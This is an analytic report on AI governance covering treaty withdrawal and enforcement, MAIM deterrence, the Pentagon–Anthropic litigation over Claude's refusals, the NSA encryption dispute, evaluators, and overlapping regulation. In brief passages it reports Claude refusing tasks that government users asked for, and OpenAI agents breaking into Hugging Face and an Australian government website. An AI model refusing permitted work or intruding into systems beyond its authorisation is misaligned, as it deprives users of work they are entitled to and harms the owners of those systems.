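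An insincere government could use the same gap to bomb a competitor's best data centres and call the attack protective. The ban on seizing territory or changing regimes limits what an attacker may openly aim for, but it would not rule this out. The victim would have promised not to retaliate against genuine Protective Actions, but it would deny that this was one. Both sides could then escalate while claiming to uphold the agreement.

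A safe harbour would reduce both dangers. A state that switched off the suspected chips and admitted inspectors within hours could be immune from attack during the inspection. An honest government could then easily prove its innocence, and refusal would be better evidence of a violation than most intelligence reports. The drafts require access within 24 hours once the council approves an inspection, but they do not guarantee the state's safety from attack in the meantime.

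### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a similar kind of deterrence could work without a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to gain a dominant lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with spies or covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Each state would know this and hold back.

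The proposal draws on the same belief that makes ordinary penalties fail, which is that a lead in AI is decisive. If that is true, G is enormous for the leader, but rivals also have an enormous amount to lose, so d should rise. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend making the threats more stable by clarifying the steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and improving transparency.

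| | MIRI drafts | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Credible evidence of work towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement | A rival's bid for dominance, as each state judges it |
| Are there agreed limits? | Yes, mainly in FLOP | Not required |
| Who inspects | Agreed inspectors, with national intelligence | Mainly national intelligence |
| Who reviews an attack | The executive council, afterwards | Nobody |

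The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised that comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everybody would notice, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first, in peacetime, because of what a rival's computers might soon produce. The state loses to its rival if it waits too long, but if it acts early it may start a war over an ordinary commercial model.

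David Abecassis, who helped write the MIRI report draft, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal needs clearer and earlier red lines. Such lines would bring MAIM closer to a treaty, since two rivals can hardly share a red line without some understanding of where it lies and how each would check whether the other had crossed it. Defenders can reply that governments may never sign such a treaty, while fear of sabotage already exists. This is a good reason to study how to make sabotage less dangerous, but a poor reason to rely on sabotage, because a state that is unsure whether its rival has crossed the line has no neutral party to ask.

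### How states have left arms control treaties

A state facing penalties may prefer to withdraw from the treaty, and most arms control treaties allow this. The state must usually decide that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests and give notice that it is withdrawing.

| Treaty | Notice | What the leaving state must do besides giving notice |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Explain the extraordinary events |
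| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Explain the extraordinary events |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | Explain the extraordinary events |
| New START | 3 months | Explain the extraordinary events |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year | Nothing |
| MIRI drafts | 12 months | Remove or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment |

North Korea suspended its 1993 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect immediately, claiming that only one day of the old notice remained. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. Within a week the Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that it return to the treaty, but it has kept its weapons. The notice period was meant to give others time to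 respond, but nobody was prepared to use force, and North Korea had already learned much of what it needed while it was a member.

The end of the INF Treaty was more orderly. After talks about Russia's 9M729 missile failed, the United States gave six months' notice in February 2019 and left in August. Sixteen days later, it tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did, but dropped that promise in 2025. Withdrawal freed the United States from a treaty it believed Russia was violating, but also ended Russia's obligation to comply.

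In February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. The treaty had no clause for suspension. Russia stopped exchanging data and refused inspections but said it would respect the treaty's limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no new agreement in place.

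Governments may be more tempted to suspend an AI treaty than to withdraw from it, because they can stop inspections at once and still claim to be keeping to the limits. Satellites could partly check such a claim for missiles, but a training run inside a closed data centre would be much harder to see. The MIRI drafts have no expiry date, which avoids one of New START's problems, but their article on withdrawal does not mention suspension. A treaty could state that refusing inspectors counts as notice of withdrawal and starts the same obligations.

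### Leaving without the chips

Article XV of the MIRI drafts gives each party the right to withdraw, as an exercise of its "national sovereignty", with 12 months' notice. During that year, the party must help the agency certify that the party will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must move every chip cluster above the sixteen-H100 limit, and its equipment for making advanced chips, to a place under approved control or make them permanently inoperable. Other states may still take Protective Actions against it after it leaves.

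A state that withdrew under these rules would no longer have to contribute to the agreement's budget, attend its meetings or accept routine inspections. It would still be barred from training large models, and regaining that freedom is probably the main reason it would want to leave. It would also lose AI services that members could still run on monitored chips. The clause therefore lets a state leave the organisation while keeping it bound by the ban, and a government could fairly say that this is no longer a right to withdraw in the usual sense.

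This follows from MIRI's view of the danger, because an ordinary exit clause would let any party end everyone else's protection. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. The nearest precedent may be Security Council Resolution 1887 of 2009, which encouraged suppliers of nuclear goods to reserve a right to take them back if the buyer ended its safeguards agreement. That approach suits the many countries that import their AI chips, but it fits less well where a country would have to surrender machines it had designed and built, as the Netherlands might have to do with ASML's machines.

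Such conditions could also discourage states from joining. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer argued in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that exit clauses can help governments accept deeper commitments, because they know they can leave if a bargain turns out badly. A parliament that approved the MIRI agreement would accept a ban that only others could lift. A fixed review would give it some reassurance if a broad majority could use the review to end the chip rules once researchers had learned to make superintelligence safe. The drafts provide for a conference every three years but do not give it this power.

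The year of notice also creates a practical problem, because the leaving state would still have its chips at the start and the drafts set no timetable for removing them within the 12 months. If it expelled the inspectors on the first day, 10,000 H100s running for a year could perform about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 125 times the limit for a single training run. This would break the agreement, which still binds the state during the notice period, but the other parties could again respond only with sanctions or force. Requiring the state to switch off its large clusters under inspection when it gives notice would make the year much safer.

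Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that the draft does not adopt. The United States and China could install kill switches that let either permanently disable the other's chips. The penalty would be quick, but a hacker or a mistaken official could trigger it, and one government could threaten to use it in an unrelated quarrel. Alternatively, chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep running. A state that left would lose its approvals, and its chips would stop without anyone having to attack them. But unless the treaty limited the grounds for refusal, a single member could extract concessions from another by threatening to shut down the chips its hospitals and businesses rely on.

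Countries could also place their most important chips in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner withdrew. The host and the owner would then need protection from each other. All of these measures require governments to give up physical control before any dispute begins, which is far more than the United States and Russia accepted in their missile treaties.

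## Disputes between a government and an AI company

A government that joined an AI treaty would carry out most of its duties by giving orders to companies, and the companies might refuse. The treaty's procedures wouldn't cover the resulting dispute, because companies wouldn't be parties to the treaty. The two sides would have to rely on domestic law, bargaining, or one of the few international bodies where companies and governments both have a seat.

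### The routes open to each side

When the government is a customer, the contract is the starting point for settling a dispute. Under the US Contract Disputes Act of 1978, a supplier takes its claim to the official in charge of the contract and can then appeal to a specialised board or to the Court of Federal Claims. The supplier normally has to keep working during the dispute. The government can end most contracts for its own convenience if it pays for the work already done. These rules settle disputes over what an existing contract requires, but do not help when the two sides cannot agree on a new one.

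Licensing gives a government power even over companies it does not buy from. A regulator can refuse a licence or attach conditions, and the company can usually appeal. The United States licenses new drugs and nuclear reactors, but no federal law requires a licence for a frontier model.

A company that thinks an official has broken the law can ask a court to review the decision. Judges check whether the official had the power to act, followed the required steps, had evidence for the stated reasons and respected the company's constitutional rights, but they generally don't consider whether the decision was wise.

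Companies also make voluntary commitments, such as those in the White House Accord. Courts are unlikely to enforce these, but officials can cite them when asking a company for a favour, and a company that wants government contracts has a reason to agree.

### What the Pentagon wanted and Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the relationship broke down. The Pentagon's terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used the model nor enforce the terms by technical means.

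In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, says Anthropic told him that the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Secretary Pete Hegseth later accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

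On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

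The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Congress allows only the federal appeals court in Washington to hear challenges under one of them. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March, and they reached opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Washington appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
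|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
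| Notice before the decision | Required | Could come afterwards |
| Result | Designation set aside and wider bans blocked | Exclusion stands |

In the California case, the government changed its account of the danger. Michael first warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A new version must completely replace the old one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version first. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. It also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether it could trust the company.

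Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the ultimatum. The Pentagon set out its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, written after the public announcements, in which it complained among other things about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a hearing and gone beyond the statute. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The Pentagon can still buy its AI elsewhere under the ruling.

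The appeals court started from the broader wording of the 2018 law. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. One known case, according to Judge Lin's order, involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic had also questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation, from press reports in the court record, as the January capture of Venezuela's president. Anthropic says this was a misunderstanding and told the Pentagon before the designation that it had no objection.

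The majority's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law covers the risk that anybody will manipulate a product so as to deny the government its function.
2. Training a model to refuse tasks is manipulation in this sense, whatever the motive.
3. The Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, so it will depend on how Anthropic chooses to train them.
4. Excluding Claude therefore reduces a risk that the law covers.

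The third step is a good answer to Anthropic's point that it has no remote kill switch. The second is harder to accept, because every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. If that is enough, the law covers all of them, and Anthropic differs in having said no in a negotiation. Judge Karen Henderson made a similar objection in dissent. She read the statute's list of verbs, which includes "sabotage", as describing deceptive and subversive acts. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, she warned that the majority's reading makes any contractor willing to enforce its own terms a certain risk.

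The government's best argument is that a commander needs to know beforehand whether a system will work, and an honest supplier with firm principles can leave that as uncertain as a dishonest or hostile one. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, against fifteen for Anthropic, makes this case in Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that the California ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". But this is mainly an argument for buying from another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easy. The designation went further by stopping contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. That is also reasonable to defend, since a contractor's product may fail if the model inside it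 refuses a task. Hegseth's original order would have stopped an aircraft maker from using Claude even in its payroll department, and there is no comparable case for that.

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes because the definitions differ. But they are hard to reconcile on free speech, because the courts examined the same few weeks of events and disagreed about why the government acted.

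On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. In mid-November, Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing, with the exclusion in force.

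### The request to pause cryptography research

The Pentagon gave Anthropic an order, whereas the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, apparently made a request. In 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, and reported them to the government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been going on since the summer, that Google was involved to a lesser extent, and that the companies thought they could plausibly break the encryption with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work. The New York Times, as summarised by Digg in December, reported that the NSA also wanted any further research limited to a small team coordinating with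 the agency.

On 2 December the NSA urged everybody to move faster to new encryption and said that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some systems in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the coordinated statements of 5 December as an attempt to calm things down.

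In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods. They said they were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anybody develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they defended the research by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

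It is unclear whether this counts as a refusal. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused, and on 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). When a request is made in private, outsiders cannot tell what the government asked for or whether anybody complied.

The substantive disagreement is about who gains most from further research. Research can help defenders because the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone looks for them, and defenders need to know how urgent the repairs are. The NSA reportedly worried that China might steal the work from companies that largely police their own security. Both concerns can be right at different times. Once researchers know that an encryption system is unsafe, defenders already have a reason to replace it, so a finished attack would help them little but be very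 valuable to a thief. That favours stopping work on a known weakness until people have replaced the system, while continuing to look for unknown ones. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, but many other organisations will take longer.

No law plainly lets the NSA halt private mathematical research, though the government can classify research it pays for, and export controls restrict sending some technical information abroad. A ban on publication would have to overcome the constitutional protection of speech. In 1979 the government had to sue to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, and to show the judge why publication would be dangerous. It persuaded the judge to block the article, but abandoned the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar material.

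Officials avoid that burden by making a request. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it was critical that the companies act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". VandeHei also reports that the administration has privately rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He regards the cooperation over encryption as smart and proactive, which it may have been. But a company that disagreed would have no published standard to cite and no obvious decision to appeal, and it would have seen what happened to Anthropic after Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

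### Who has to go to court

The side that must sue pays for the case, usually bears some burden of proof, and is subject to the other side's decision until a judge rules. In Anthropic's case, which side had to wait depended on the court. The California judge suspended the government's measures in March, so the government had to wait. On 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war. Anthropic then waited until September, 200 days after it had filed. It had told the California court that reinstating the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

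| Situation | Who must start a case? | What happens until a judge rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Government excludes a supplier | The company | The exclusion applies unless a judge suspends it |
| Government asks for a pause | Nobody, unless the government tries to compel it | The company decides |
| Law requires approval before release | The company, after a refusal | The model stays unreleased |
| Law lets the government block a model only through a court | The government | The model stays available unless a judge issues an interim order |

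### Prior approval or proof before a judge

The last two rows correspond to proposals before Congress or circulating there. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Anthropic drafted and had been circulating a confidential bill, which Politico published in October. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that rule. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

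From 1938, a company could sell a new drug in the United States if the Food and Drug Administration did not object within a fixed period, normally 60 days. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in other countries, Congress required companies to get the agency's approval first.

A simple example shows how the costs fall. Suppose companies produce 50 advanced models a year and one of them is dangerous. Approval takes 60 days and always catches the dangerous one. Under the court rule nobody waits, but the government needs 20 days after release to gather evidence and win an order. Approval then costs 49 × 60 = 2,940 days of delay to safe models, while the court rule costs 20 days with a dangerous model on the market. Approval is the better rule if

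harm from one day of the dangerous model > (2,940 ÷ 20) × cost of one day's delay to a safe model,

that is, if it is more than 147 times as great. This could easily be true of a model that helps people make biological weapons, and is much less likely for one that gives bad medical advice. The result also changes if the company publishes the model's weights, because people will keep their copies after the order. With a year of exposure instead of 20 days, the ratio falls to about 8.

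Neither procedure would catch every dangerous model, and they would tend to make opposite mistakes. A licensing agency has an incentive to refuse too often, because an official who approves a harmful model will be blamed for it, while few people notice a useful model that arrives late. A judge asked to find an *imminent catastrophe* will probably allow too much, because the evidence may be uncertain until the harm is close, and the company holds most of it. If experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, most people would want to keep the model off the market, but a court could reasonably say that the government had not proved its case. The standard of proof may therefore matter more than which side has to sue. But judges defer to the government on national security, as the Washington court did, so the government's burden might be lighter than the bill's wording suggests.

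One possible compromise is modeled on merger law. American companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and the government has to go to court if it wants to stop the merger. In the example, a 30-day wait for AI models would halve the delay to safe models. It would also prevent any exposure if the government obtained an interim order before the wait ended. The company would have to submit its test results with the notification, because otherwise the government would spend the 30 days requesting them.

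A rule that applies only once a model is released would also miss what companies do with models internally. The models that found the flaws in encryption were unreleased, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

### Evaluators as neutral fact-finders

Judges and regulators need someone to tell them what a model can do. The company's staff know the most but have a stake in the answer, and the government may be the company's opponent, as the Pentagon was in its dispute with Anthropic. An outside evaluator can establish the facts, as inspectors do under a treaty. It could have told the Pentagon within days that Anthropic could not access a model once it was installed, which the government accepted only after months of litigation. An evaluator could not have settled whether Anthropic ought to accept "all lawful uses" of its models, because that is not a factual question.

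Evaluators are of limited use if a company can suppress what they find. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

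Anthropic's terms for METR look somewhat stronger than OpenAI's terms. "Confidential" can describe almost everything in an AI laboratory, so OpenAI's right to redact could be broad, and a report delayed by a few months may appear after a newer model has replaced the one it describes. But OpenAI has given access to four groups with different methods, and a company would find it harder to dismiss a finding that several of them share. METR works at both companies and can compare them.

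METR's staff are in a weaker position than the examiners inside large banks to whom Anthropic likens them. Bank examiners work for the government and have a legal right to enter, so a bank cannot end the relationship after a bad report. METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it examines. METR does have the advantage on openness, because bank examiners' reports are normally secret. In a dispute with a government, an evaluator's report would be much more convincing if a neutral person ruled on contested redactions, the report showed where the company had removed something, and the company promised to continue access until the dispute was over.

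### ICANN and the name .amazon

In multi-stakeholder governance, companies, technical experts and civil society groups help make rules alongside governments. The leading example is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. Its board makes the decisions, and governments advise it through a committee. Companies have their own groups, which help write policy and choose some board members.

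In 2012 the retailer Amazon applied to run the domain ending .amazon. It owned the trademark in many countries, and the word was not on ICANN's list of protected geographical names. Brazil and Peru objected on behalf of the Amazon region. They argued that a private company should not control the name of a place where millions of people live, and that the region might want the domain for its own public purposes.

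In practice, the advisory committee could block Amazon's application only by consensus, and the United States at first would not agree to do so. In July 2013 the United States decided to stay neutral, and the committee advised rejection. ICANN's rules treated such advice as a strong presumption against the applicant, and the board's committee on new domains rejected the application in May 2014.

Amazon then used ICANN's independent review process, in which outside arbitrators examine whether the board has followed ICANN's rules. In July 2017 the panel ruled for Amazon. The governments had given no reasons for their advice, and the board had deferred to it without deciding for itself whether there was a sound public-policy reason to refuse. The panel also found it unfair that the advisory committee had not let Amazon submit a written statement. It recommended that the board promptly reconsider,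 but did not award Amazon the domain.

Two years of talks followed between Amazon and the eight countries of the Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization. Amazon had offered the countries about $5 million worth of e-readers and web hosting, but they declined and wanted a share in running the domain. In May 2019 the board accepted a plan that the countries had not agreed to. The plan let them block names of cultural importance and gave each country, and their organisation, one address under .amazon for non-commercial use. Brazil protested and Colombia asked the board to reconsider, without success. The domain went live in 2020, eight years after the application.

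A company with a seat and a right of review prevailed over eight governments, although the review only made ICANN give proper reasons. The outcome also depended heavily on the United States, because the governments' objection had no force until Washington stopped opposing it. An AI company could use a similar right to demand reasons when a group of governments advises an international body against its model. But ICANN could settle the dispute because it controlled the one thing at stake, an entry in the internet's central list of domains, whereas no international body controls whether a company can run a model.

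States have kept the decisive role in AI diplomacy. Companies attended the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023, but only governments and the European Union signed its declaration. Civil groups could attend the plenary meetings on the Council of Europe's AI convention, but from early 2023 governments moved the drafting to a group that excluded civil groups. Companies can attend the UN's Global Dialogue, but governments choose the co-chairs and negotiate the terms. Consultation gives companies and civil groups influence, often a great deal, but not a ruling they can use against a government.

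### Open Global Investment and the host government

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more private companies develop AGI and open their ownership to investors around the world, so that foreigners could have a stake in AI as shareholders. Stronger corporate governance and measures against expropriation would protect the investors, and the host government would set the safety rules. Governments could add international agreements if they wanted them. Bostrom calls the model very imperfect but thinks it more practical than a new international project, especially if AGI arrives soon, because companies, stock exchanges and investment law already exist.

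Unlike Forethought's version of Intelsat, the model requires outsiders to trust the host country's law. Intelsat's foreign members had votes under a treaty, but a foreign shareholder depends on that law for a claim to profits and perhaps a vote on directors. In ordinary times the law protects foreign shareholders fairly well. Directors owe duties to all shareholders, and the US Supreme Court held in 1931 that the Constitution's promise of compensation for seized property covers foreign owners from friendly countries. Some foreign owners can also seek arbitration under an investment treaty, though Chinese owners of an American company cannot.

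A host government could get around these protections in several ways. It could nationalise the company and pay for it. It could leave the shares alone and tax away most of the profit, which arbitrators do not usually treat as seizure. It could freeze the holdings of particular foreigners under sanctions law, which typically brings no compensation because the owners keep their title. Or it could take control of what the AI does while letting the shareholders keep their dividends.

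Even full payment at the market price may protect investors poorly. Suppose an AI company has a 10% chance of building AGI and being worth $50 trillion, and will otherwise be worth $1 trillion. Its expected value is

0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1 = $5.9 trillion.

Now suppose everybody expects the host government to nationalise the company if it succeeds, and to pay the price at which the shares traded beforehand, *P*. Investors will pay no more than they expect to receive, so

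P = 0.1 × P + 0.9 × 1, which gives P = $1 trillion.

The government has followed the law and paid the owners the market price, yet the foreign investors get no share in the success, because investors expected the seizure and the price already excluded the value of that success. If investors expected the government to seize only half of the successful companies, the price would be about $3.6 trillion.

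Past cases suggest that legal victories alone do not protect shareholders against a determined government. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to the former majority owners of Yukos, an oil company it had broken up. The Dutch Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last challenge to the award in October 2025, but Russia refuses to pay, so the owners have had to pursue its assets abroad.

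The dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, is a closer parallel. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take power over the company's decisions because it feared the owner would move technology and production away. An Amsterdam court suspended the Chinese chief executive and placed almost all the shares under outside management. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and European carmakers began to run short of chips. The Dutch minister suspended his order in November, but the court's measures remained in place. China's control of chips that Europe needed helped the owner more than its rights as a shareholder did.

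Bostrom's investors would be safest where their own countries have similar leverage, as the Netherlands does through ASML and Taiwan through TSMC. Investors from most countries could rely only on the law. A treaty could help them by setting compensation in advance as a share of the company's later profits instead of a fixed price. In the example above, this would restore the shares' value to $5.9 trillion, if a government powerful enough to own AGI kept paying.

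## Several governments with power over one company

A large AI company has to deal with governments besides the one where it has its headquarters. A country can regulate companies based in its territory, foreign companies that sell to its residents, and often conduct abroad that does damage at home. When two or more authorities can lawfully regulate the same conduct, they have overlapping jurisdiction. OpenAI, for example, answers to California and the US government because it is based there, and to the European Union because it has customers there. In June 2026 one of its AI agents broke into an Australian government website, which gave Australia a claim to jurisdiction too.

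### Rules that differ and rules that conflict

Two different rules do not conflict if a company can satisfy both by following the stricter one. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws passed by California, New York and Illinois, all of which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California gives a developer 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York's law, which applies from 2027, gives it 72 hours. A company that reports such an incident to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines.

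Two rules conflict if obeying one means breaking the other. In May 2025 an American judge hearing the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with an exception for data needed in legal claims. If that exception did not cover a lawsuit in New York, OpenAI could not obey both the judge and European law.

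A company can avoid many conflicts by offering a different version of its product in each country. That is harder when the rules concern the model itself. The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, though the next administration dropped it. If the US government revived such a rule and refused a licence, a company could not give European inspectors a copy of the weights without breaking American law.

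If governments' rules differ but don't conflict, the governments can leave them as they are, at some cost to the company. If the rules conflict, one government has to give way or someone has to choose between them.

### One authority leads and a board settles disagreements

The European Union's data protection regulation of 2016, the GDPR, has the most developed procedure for choosing. A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one national regulator, called the lead authority, in the country of its main European establishment. For many American technology companies that is Ireland. Other national regulators whose residents are affected can object to what the lead authority plans to do, and Article 65 settles the disagreement:

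1. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned.
2. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned" objection.
3. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond. If it rejects the objection, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, which consists mainly of the heads of the national regulators.
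4. The board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months if the matter is complex. If it can't reach two thirds, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority, and the chair breaks a tie.
5. The lead authority must issue a final decision that follows the board's ruling within a month. The company can then go to court.

No regulator may decide the disputed matter while the board is considering it. If two regulators disagree about who should lead, the board decides that too.

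In July 2022 the Irish regulator circulated a draft decision ordering Meta, Facebook's owner, to suspend Facebook's transfers of European users' data to the United States, but not fining it. Four regulators objected that Meta should also pay a fine, and the board agreed with them in April 2023. Ireland had opposed the fine, but the next month it had to issue a decision under its own name fining Meta €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR penalty up to that time.

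The board could not remove the underlying conflict, which was that American surveillance law could oblige Meta to hand over data that European law required it to protect. The conflict eased only after the US government changed its surveillance rules and the European Commission accepted them as adequate in July 2023.

The procedure also depends on the company having a European base. When Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so there was no lead authority and any national regulator could act alone. OpenAI made its Dublin office its European base in 2024. A company can in effect choose its main regulator by choosing where to put its base. The board is partly a check on countries that regulate such companies leniently to keep them.

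Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the Commission alone enforces the rules for developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities supervise most products built on those models. They can ask the Commission to act against a developer, but they can't overrule it.

| | GDPR | AI Act, general-purpose models | AI Act, most other AI systems |
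|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts first? | Lead national authority | Commission | Any national authority |
| Who settles a disagreement between regulators? | Board of national regulators | No such procedure, since only the Commission decides | Commission |
| Normal time limit | Up to two and a half months | None | Six months, or 60 days for banned uses |

In the European Union, a national authority that restricts a dangerous AI system notifies the others. If one of them objects, the European Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. If it was justified, every member state must act against the system. Otherwise, the first country must lift its restriction.

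Giving the Commission sole power over frontier models avoids the delay and inconsistency of 27 regulators. It also removes the safeguard that worked in the Meta case, because no group of national regulators can force a reluctant Commission to impose a fine. Both arrangements work because the member states have accepted a common law and court. The United States and China share neither, so a joint board of their AI regulators would have no higher authority to make a losing member comply.

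### Federal law over state law

In a federal country, the central government can override its states' laws. American lawyers call this preemption. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a statute. A president cannot do so by order alone, and a federal agency can do so only within the powers Congress has given it.

President Trump's administration has nevertheless tried to limit state AI laws without a statute. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), an executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is invalid to the extent that it conflicts with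 federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

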